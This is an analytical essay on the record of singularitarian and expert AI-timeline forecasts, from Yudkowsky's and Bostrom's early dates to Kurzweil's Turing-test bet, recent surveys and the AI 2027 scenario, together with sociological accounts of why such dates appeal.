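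Garfinkel considered two misses fairly clear-cut: nanotechnology by 2010, and the belief that a small team at the Singularity Institute could build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute had begun designing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel hadn't evaluated the technical work, but he knew of no promising later research that built on it.

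His other examples bear on overconfidence about how AI would develop, not when. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", where a few programmers with modest computers find some deep insights and their program rewrites itself until it can take over the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. AI has since required enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. But Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a hand-built encyclopaedia of common sense that now looks like a dead end.

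Garfinkel also objected that Yudkowsky had put the risk of AI catastrophe at around 50 percent by the early 2010s, when the published arguments for it still had large gaps. That estimate is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the predicted dates that have already passed, because a reader has to agree with Garfinkel about the arguments to count it as a mistake.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had repudiated his early work, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. Their other main replies were that he was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and that Garfinkel had picked out his failures.

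The repudiation counts for something, but people disagree about what it covers. Some defenders say that Yudkowsky openly admitted his early predictions were wrong. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes dwelt instead on his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe. A person can correct that mistake and still be too sure about how and when AI will arrive. But Yudkowsky does seem to have become less sure about dates. In 2001 he gave a single fifteen-year period a 90% probability. By 2008 he was telling the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that nobody could time a fundamental breakthrough, and that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, was no help with AI.

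Yudkowsky helped to found an institute partly because he thought nanotechnology was about to become deadly. His age at the time is a weaker excuse for a belief that shaped his career than it would be for an offhand remark. Garfinkel also found the old belief uncomfortably similar to the new one, since both involved a very high probability of near-term extinction from an emerging technology, and few other people agreed with either.

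The complaint about selection is harder to answer, and Garfinkel conceded much of it in advance. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. A test of calibration requires knowing how often someone is wrong, which a handful of chosen failures can't show. They can still show that Yudkowsky is capable of a serious mistake while feeling almost certain, which is relevant to a reader deciding whether to accept a near-certain forecast from him.

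In reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. But he thought a mixed record was unavoidable for anyone breaking new ground, and that more cautious people had clean records largely because they had made no big claims. He would scale down Yudkowsky's probabilities but still give great weight to his ideas. Ngo argued that a funder in such an uncertain field will usually make the same decision whether a claim deserves Yudkowsky's 90 percent confidence or only 45 percent.

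This works for moderate probabilities but fails near certainty. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's estimate of doom from AI to be about 99.99 percent. At that figure, preventing a fatal pandemic matters in only one possible future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50 percent, it matters in one out of two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. The same problem arises with dates. In 2001, Yudkowsky's confidence led him to dismiss any preparation for 2050, while someone who took his idea seriously but not his probabilities would have kept open the option of preparing.

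### Doubters inside the movement

Many transhumanists objected to such forecasts at the time. When Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that computing power would become infinite four years after machines matched human researchers, Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as intelligence. In October 2000, another list member, Andrew Lias (2000), wrote that believers in human-level AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with overconfident dates. He thought an explosion of intelligence might come by 2020, in 2520 or the next day. He also warned that it was just as dangerous to assume that every forecast was too optimistic.

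In *Superlative Summary* (2007), an exchange on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, one participant made a similar complaint, describing the AI developers Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss as "visibly miscalibrated for years". A comment added in brackets called for very wide error bars, since people generally make theirs too narrow.

Nick Bostrom is the most useful of the cautious insiders because he set out a case for an early date and later said how far he believed it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that a human-level mind would need between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The lower figure came from Moravec's work on the retina, and the upper one from simulating every neuron separately. If computers kept improving, the fastest machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015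 and 2024. He added a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's methods in about fifteen years, by 2012. Superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, so he outlined a case for it arriving by 2033.

Readers easily mistook this for a prediction that superintelligence would arrive by 2033. In a postscript dated March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 percent. This shows that a leading transhumanist could consider an early date worth preparing for without thinking it likely. But he added the figure ten years after the original paper, so it doesn't show how confident he was in 1998.

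### How much an old miss should count

Quiggin's comparison with fusion, which implies that the wait never gets shorter, fits some forecasters but not others. Yudkowsky moved his date earlier. Kurzweil may be wrong, but he has kept to 2029 for more than two decades, so his wait has shrunk to about three years.

Most of Quiggin's article is his review of Kurzweil, *Singularity draft review* (2005). He had already reposted it in *Singularity review repost* (2012), seeing little need to change it. He mainly argued that rapid progress in computing had not spread to the rest of life. Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Cars were no faster than a generation earlier, and biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the Pill. These examples are good evidence against Kurzweil's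 vision of everything changing at once, but much weaker evidence about when a computer will match human intelligence.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin connects the two questions through the price of computing. If the price is *p* and demand has an elasticity of *ε*, total spending on computing is proportional to *p*<sup>1−*ε*</sup>. When the price falls a thousandfold, spending doubles if the elasticity is 1.1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and halves if it is 0.9. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. Superintelligent agents could change that and take over the economy, or AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely alone. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says nobody can be sure, which is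 much more tentative than his joke about fusion. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (2026), he also points to the lack of productivity growth four years after ChatGPT, though this too measures AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) disputed the predicted date of the Singularity, though he didn't think human-level AI was impossible. He argued mainly from his experience in theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly without knowing how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. He thought AI still had many such questions, and that even the best mathematicians had never been able to say how far they were from solving a great problem. He added that the more remote a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it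 was the wrong goal.

When pressed for a number, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He said people had thought heavier-than-air flight was fifty years away or impossible when it was a century away, and still thought so when it was five years away. Yudkowsky was right, because Aaronson's argument supports a very wide range of dates and gives no reason to favor those centuries away. AI's progress since 2024 makes Aaronson's guess look much too late.

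The critics' inference from past misses doesn't depend on either man's timetable. Suppose a listener thinks these forecasters' "90 percent" predictions come true either 90 percent or 30 percent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. A miss has a 10 percent chance at the first rate and a 70 percent chance at the second, so one miss makes the odds seven to one in favour of the second. The listener should then give the next "90 percent" prediction about a 38 percent chance of coming true. A second, independent miss lowers that only to about 31 percent.

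The misses in the table clearly overlap. Two of the six entries are Yudkowsky's, he and Clemmensen belonged to the same mailing list, and Vinge and Moravec both relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The critics may have only two or three separate failures, but this matters less than one might expect, because one very confident failure is enough to justify a large discount. The calculation does assume that the next forecaster resembles the last one, which is the part of the argument most open to challenge.

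In 1998 Bostrom argued that AI's past failures were no argument against its future success. He accepted Moravec's explanation that slow computers had held AI back, and thought this cause was disappearing. His own postscripts weaken this argument, because they show that other obstacles remained after hardware improved. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, within the period he had predicted, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

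A forecaster in 2026 has evidence that nobody had in 2000. Yudkowsky was reasoning about a program he hadn't written, whereas people can now test working systems and measure how quickly they improve. If an old forecast failed because its author knew only the price of computing, its failure is weak evidence about a new forecast that starts from those measurements. Past failures are more relevant when the new forecast uses the same reasoning. An AI company that predicts human-level AI by the date it expects its own research plan to succeed has far more to show than Yudkowsky did in January 2001, but like him it is counting on solving problems it hasn't yet met.

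## The case that they were right about AI and others were too slow

Lists of expired predictions leave out the people who expected human-level AI to take much longer, and many of those people now look wrong too. The singularitarians took the possibility of human-level AI seriously when few researchers would discuss it in public. Some of the dates they predicted haven't passed yet, and AI is closer to fulfilling those predictions than most experts thought it would be by now.

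Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Around that time, he wrote in reply to comments on his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that most of the people he knew who worked on human-level AI kept it out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

### What AI can do now

AI models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have gone further in mathematics, where the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

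The same models do worse when a job is messy and involves other people. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It considers the gap between performance on clean tests and on this kind of work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

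### Legg's estimate

Legg had ties to the singularitarians and had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. By 2009 he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In his blog post he turned this guess into a probability distribution, with 2025 still the most likely year, an average of 2028, and a 90 percent chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, barring a global catastrophe. These estimates allowed for a much longer delay than his earlier range.

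Legg argued that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle, leaving algorithms as the remaining problem. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020, and one did in 2022. Neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, but they understood the cortex poorly, and he doubted they would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would make progress sooner, and that within ten years they would produce generative models able to do the cortex's job. Large language models are generative models, and researchers developed them without first understanding the cortex. Their design isn't among the techniques he listed, but he was right about which field would make the progress.

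Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, objected to Legg's 90 percent confidence. He wrote that if people with similar knowledge gave widely scattered dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted the sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection was sound even if Legg turns out to be right about the date, because Legg could still have had too little reason to be 90 percent sure.

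Legg has since defined his terms more carefully. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now gives a 50 percent chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If "roughly human level" meant minimal AGI, he has kept the same date for about fifteen years. If it meant full AGI, his date has slipped into the early 2030s but is still within his 2009 range. Today's models already meet parts of the full AGI standard in mathematics, though they don't yet clearly meet the minimal one.

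### What would count for Vinge

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he listed four ways it could happen: superhuman computers, large computer networks that "wake up", computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a machine intelligence from scratch.

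Vinge expected the singularity to come when a greater-than-human intelligence took over the work of progress, and people still do much of that work. On a generous reading, a mathematician working with a 2026 model could already count as such an intelligence. But Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't count that as the singularity.

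Vinge also wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of such complex machines, and computers would be very powerful but never "wake up". That didn't happen. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that AI would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. This was a better guess than the Extropians' hardware calculation. He has been right about much of the path, but the event itself still has four years left to happen.

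### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, with the proceeds going to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges chat by text with people and machines and try to tell them apart.

Turing left out many details, so the two men supplied their own in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee chooses three judges and three people for the computer to compete against. Each judge chats with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

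- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

AI models have already passed shorter tests. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which each judge chatted with two hidden participants at once. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models passed in conversations of five and 15 minutes, and quotes Jones calling it "relatively easy" to prompt them to do so. In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a pass in Finland, but argued that one success doesn't show whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

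Kapor's two hours are eight times as long as the longest of Jones and Bergen's conversations. A judge could use the time to teach the candidate an unfamiliar game, or to return to something it mentioned ninety minutes earlier. The bet is easier in another way, because a judge may call all four candidates human and has to compare them only when ranking them. Luck would also matter, since a computer with a 60 percent chance of convincing any one judge has about a 65 percent chance of convincing at least two out of three, if the judges decide independently. The rules require at least three such trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

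Kurzweil has held to the stricter standard. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 for supposedly passing a Turing test, he published a transcript to show how poorly it did. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Given recent results, he now has a good chance of winning.

Winning the bet would now prove less than Kurzweil expected. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his view that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". But a model can already sound human for 15 minutes and still struggle to manage a shop. Kurzweil could therefore win in 2029 and be wrong about his broader prediction that AI will be able to do everything a person can by then.

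### What the experts expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and was still 2060 in the 2022 survey. A single year of rapid progress, which included the launch of ChatGPT, then brought it 13 years closer.

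These researchers had no firm view of the date, and their answers changed with how the question was asked. They gave a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, though this is almost the same event as automating every task. People who named a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

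The researchers' forecasts of smaller steps are easier to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Of those he could score by 2023, the researchers had predicted six too early and six too late.

The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and the forecasts were much less accurate. The researchers gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones that AI had already reached or was about to reach. In eight cases the true date was outside their 90 percent range. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though one had beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

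Alexander suspects that many of the respondents chose a number of years that sounded about right for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Charles Platt had accused AI enthusiasts of repeating "thirty years" decade after decade, and mainstream researchers had a milder form of the same habit. The number of years they gave in 2016 happened to be right, so the habit did not hurt those forecasts.

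The researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. Todd cites another survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers typically expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey.

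Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions about politics and economics. One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90 percent range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

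That question is close enough to the Kurzweil–Kapor bet to compare them. If a computer meets all four requirements by 2029, it will do so 31 years before the superforecasters' median and six years before the start of their range. They also gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI existed. Yudkowsky had given a chance of up to 10 percent that there would be no singularity by 2020, which is what happened. If Bostrom does say so by 2030, the superforecasters will have been more overconfident than Yudkowsky, in the opposite direction.

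| Who | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than a human's | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes a two-hour Turing test | By the end of 2029 |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI | 2028 (median) |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (median) |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 (median) |
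| AI researchers | 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 (median) |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May 2026. To count, an AI must outperform 90 percent of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Without that condition, the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

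The same panel also underestimated near-term progress. It forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. The panel's date of 2050 may still be right, because it could have underestimated progress on neat tasks and still be correct that messy ones will take decades. But its error about the next eight months is a reason to put less trust in its forecast for the next 24 years.

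Whether Kurzweil's forecast proves more accurate than the experts' depends on when human-level AI arrives. His date of 2029 will have been closer than the 2023 survey's 2047 if human-level AI arrives before 2038, and closer than the 2016 survey's 2061 if it arrives before 2045. He also made his forecast much earlier than they did, with less evidence. Someone who thinks the messy work will take another 20 years can accept all the evidence from mathematics and still agree with the researchers.

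### Who was too slow, and by how much

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that anything the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

His own record is a good example. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He says he wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the faster and slower trends.

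Not everyone made this mistake. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts that 421 people made about a year ahead for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
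| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Apart from Cybench, the benchmark forecasts were close, and one was too high. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. So a group with short timelines forecast AI capabilities well, and its FrontierMath forecast was closer than the one Todd made several months later. This is some of the best evidence that expecting human-level AI soon is compatible with careful forecasting. But those who expected it by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's scores doesn't show whose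 long-range date to trust.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The most detailed recent forecast in the singularitarian tradition is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. Kokotajlo also wrote a 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027*.

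Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of actual progress with the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 16 in reality. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65 percent. By August, the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

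The figure depends on how the graders average their results. In the first review, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, and averaging the individual predictions gave 75 or 84 percent. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than in the scenario, but their valuations, their scores on fixing software and the help AI gave its own developers were behind. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that. The group grades its own predictions, but it published them and their resolutions in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

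A pace below 100 percent doesn't mean the forecast failed, because *AI 2027* described the course its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a comparable forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

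The August update also estimates when AI could take over coding. Kokotajlo thinks AI now makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that this multiplier would have to reach about 20 before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He assumes that the gain, meaning the multiplier minus one, doubles every five months. The gain needs a little over four doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 20 percent faster today, the same calculation would give mid-2029.

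Like Moravec's formula, this extends a curve to a threshold, but the curve measures work that AI already does, so it includes the software that Moravec had to leave out. Its weak points are the starting value, which rests partly on reports from companies' own staff, and the assumption that the last and hardest parts of coding will be automated as steadily as the first.

### How much credit the movement earns

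Todd's results are weaker evidence for the singularitarians than they appear, because few of the people he scored are transhumanists. He found that other forecasters had underestimated progress over 18 months, but the singularitarians could still have overestimated it over 30 years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

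Defenders of the movement can also pick examples that favor it. Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg are the obvious choices because their dates haven't passed. Clemmensen and the young Yudkowsky belonged to the same circles and expected the singularity well before 2026. When enough people publish dates spread over several decades, someone's will look good in any given year. The group deserves credit for treating human-level AI as a serious prospect in this century, which many experts were unwilling to do, but less credit for predicting any particular year.

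The case for Kurzweil is harder to make because he expected developers to copy the brain, and they instead trained networks on data. According to AI Impacts, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that working models of the brain would follow soon after the data. He gave the same reason for expecting to win his bet with Kapor.

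Kurzweil was much nearer the truth than Paul Allen about what progress in AI required. Allen had argued that it would have to wait for a scientific understanding of thought. Kurzweil's basic claim was that cheaper computing would bring human-level AI one way or another, and modern AI depends on huge amounts of computing even more than his own plan did. His date could still have been luck. He allowed six years between cheap hardware and human-level software because of what he expected from brain science, and if those expectations were wrong, nothing else in his argument supports 2029 over 2045.

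Kurzweil deserves much credit for the general claim but little for the exact year. If AI reaches human level in 2029, that will be a good reason to take cheap computing seriously, but it will add little to the case for his singularity in 2045, which depends on people merging with their machines. Legg deserves more credit than Kurzweil for his method, since he expected machine learning to succeed where brain science was stuck.

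### Capable machines in an ordinary economy

Solving hard mathematics problems falls short of a singularity. Vinge expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached, until technology caused the mass unemployment that people had long predicted. Todd finds that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue surprised everyone, but at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, it was still less than a thousandth of the world's output.

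Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain why this could continue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. On this view, Kurzweil and Legg could be right about the machines even if the runaway change Vinge predicted doesn't follow.

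Singularitarians reply, with an argument that goes back to I. J. Good, that AI only has to transform AI research, not hospitals, to set off an intelligence explosion. A few companies do most of that research, and they are eager to automate it. Kapoor and his co-authors take this possibility seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds. Programs can measure whether new code runs faster, but choosing which idea deserves a year's work is more like running the café. If the gap keeps growing, AI could go on solving famous problems in mathematics while people still decide how to build its successors.

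## The case that the dates express hope and recruit support

Critics and defenders of the movement's dates usually argue about how accurate they are as forecasts. Some anthropologists, sociologists and scholars of religion have looked instead at how the dates serve the people who publish and believe them. They say that such a promise can console people who are afraid of dying, hold a scattered group together, and attract money and talent. A date that does all this is useful even if it is wrong, so its believers have less reason to correct it.

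### An apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the best-known version of this argument. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give them purified bodies to live in it. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same pattern in popular books on robotics and AI, chiefly Moravec's and Kurzweil's. In these books, people have bodies that learn slowly and die, and they enter a new, virtual world by uploading their minds. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that both men expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

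The ancient writers also thought that the end was near and that God had already decided on it. Geraci argues that evolution and exponential progress take God's place in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. A reader who wants this outcome and accepts that it is certain is left wondering only when it will happen.

In 2010 Geraci thought these ideas mattered "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". By 2018 he also doubted their accuracy, asking in *Engineering Prophecies* why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic visions when none has ever come true. He granted that Kurzweil and Moravec could point to measurable progress, which ordinary prophets can't. But Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on suggested replies to emails, and Geraci thought the leap from there to godlike machines was much larger than proponents admitted. Within eight years, AI models trained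 largely on text were solving famous problems in mathematics. Geraci couldn't have foreseen this from the religious parallel, because it concerns what people want from machines and not how the machines work.

The anthropologist Abou Farman (2020) argues in *On Not Dying* that secular people who give up the soul, the afterlife and any cosmic purpose still have to face their own deaths, and that this tension shapes the search for technological immortality. Immortalists respond by imagining the self as information that could leave the body and join a larger unfolding of intelligence in the universe. Both *On Not Dying* and *Speculative Matter* draw on Farman's fieldwork on cryonics, the biology of ageing and AI. But Langford's review, *Biopolitics In Extremis*, describes *On Not Dying* as less an ethnography of cryonics than an analysis of secular ideas about death. The book is better evidence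 of why immortality appeals to secular people than of how any of them chose a year for their predictions.

In his encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022), Farman describes cryonics as the practice around which the movement gathered, drawing in space enthusiasts, biologists and computer scientists. Cryonics complicates the idea that people choose early dates for comfort, because someone who has arranged to be frozen can take comfort in a date centuries away. If early dates console people, those who haven't arranged to be frozen should give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who have, which a survey could check. Some Extropians certainly cared about the year, including Fehlinger, who was glad to hear that the singularity might come before he was 83.

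### Promises that attract money

Since the 1990s, sociologists of expectations have studied how statements about the future affect the present. Suppose an engineer publicly promises a machine by a certain year. Funders pay for work on it, students train in the field, and rival laboratories start their own projects to keep up. By then many people are treating the promise as a target and would lose money or standing if they gave up.

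Such promises can come true. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Chipmakers did something similar with Moore's law from the 1990s, publishing shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips should achieve and when, which their suppliers used to plan. The price curve that Kurzweil extrapolated was partly the result of this planning.

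Promising early success can speed up a project only if a lack of money is holding it back. Suppose a project needs $10 billion of research and receives $200 million a year, so it will take 50 years. If a promise of success in ten years raises the funding to $1 billion a year, the promise comes true. If the project also needs an idea that nobody has had, it may spend the money and still miss the date, and funders may then refuse to pay for anything similar.

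Nanotechnology looks more like the second case. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a research funding bill that became law in 2003. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on nanotechnology. Many scientists and companies with no interest in a singularity also wanted the money, and nobody has used it to build Drexler's assembler.

AI is a better example of a promise that helped to fulfil itself. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The expectation of human-level AI therefore helped attract funding for research that has brought it closer. A forecaster whose date comes true in this way is still right, but the success is weaker evidence for their dates in fields that attract less investment.

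The movement's influence on working researchers is easy to exaggerate. Geraci found that 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one of the apocalyptic books, and more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at Kurzweil's Singularity University. But when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

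Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, interviewed transhumanists, engineers and scientists about how such visions affect decisions. She says transhumanists strategically use stories about history and technological progress to support their expectations. Their ideas are flexible enough that people with different aims can work together, though the movement also tends to fragment. Kurzweil's graph of computing since 1910 can serve as such a story. It is evidence about the price of computing, but it also presents the current moment as just before the climax of a century of progress.

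Jeffrey began her research worried about the power of technology billionaires, but found the effects of transhumanist visions "much more nuanced, complicated and marginal" than she had expected. In anti-ageing research, she contrasts the vision of a longevity pill with slow, incremental work and a scramble for funding, which bold promises don't reliably attract.

### Becker, Ćirković and the question of motive

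Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, makes a more political argument. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes the futures that Silicon Valley's leaders promise, including superintelligent AI and settlements in space, as fantasies that serve the rich and powerful. He calls the thinkers who supply these fantasies "kept futurists". He argues that humanity's greatest problems are social ones that technology can't solve.

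The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, responded with a furious review, *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026). He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. He points out that nobody needs insurance against vampires. But Becker's position is consistent if the attempt itself does harm. A government might have good reason to regulate companies that sold such insurance, and a project that can't succeed may waste more money than one that can.

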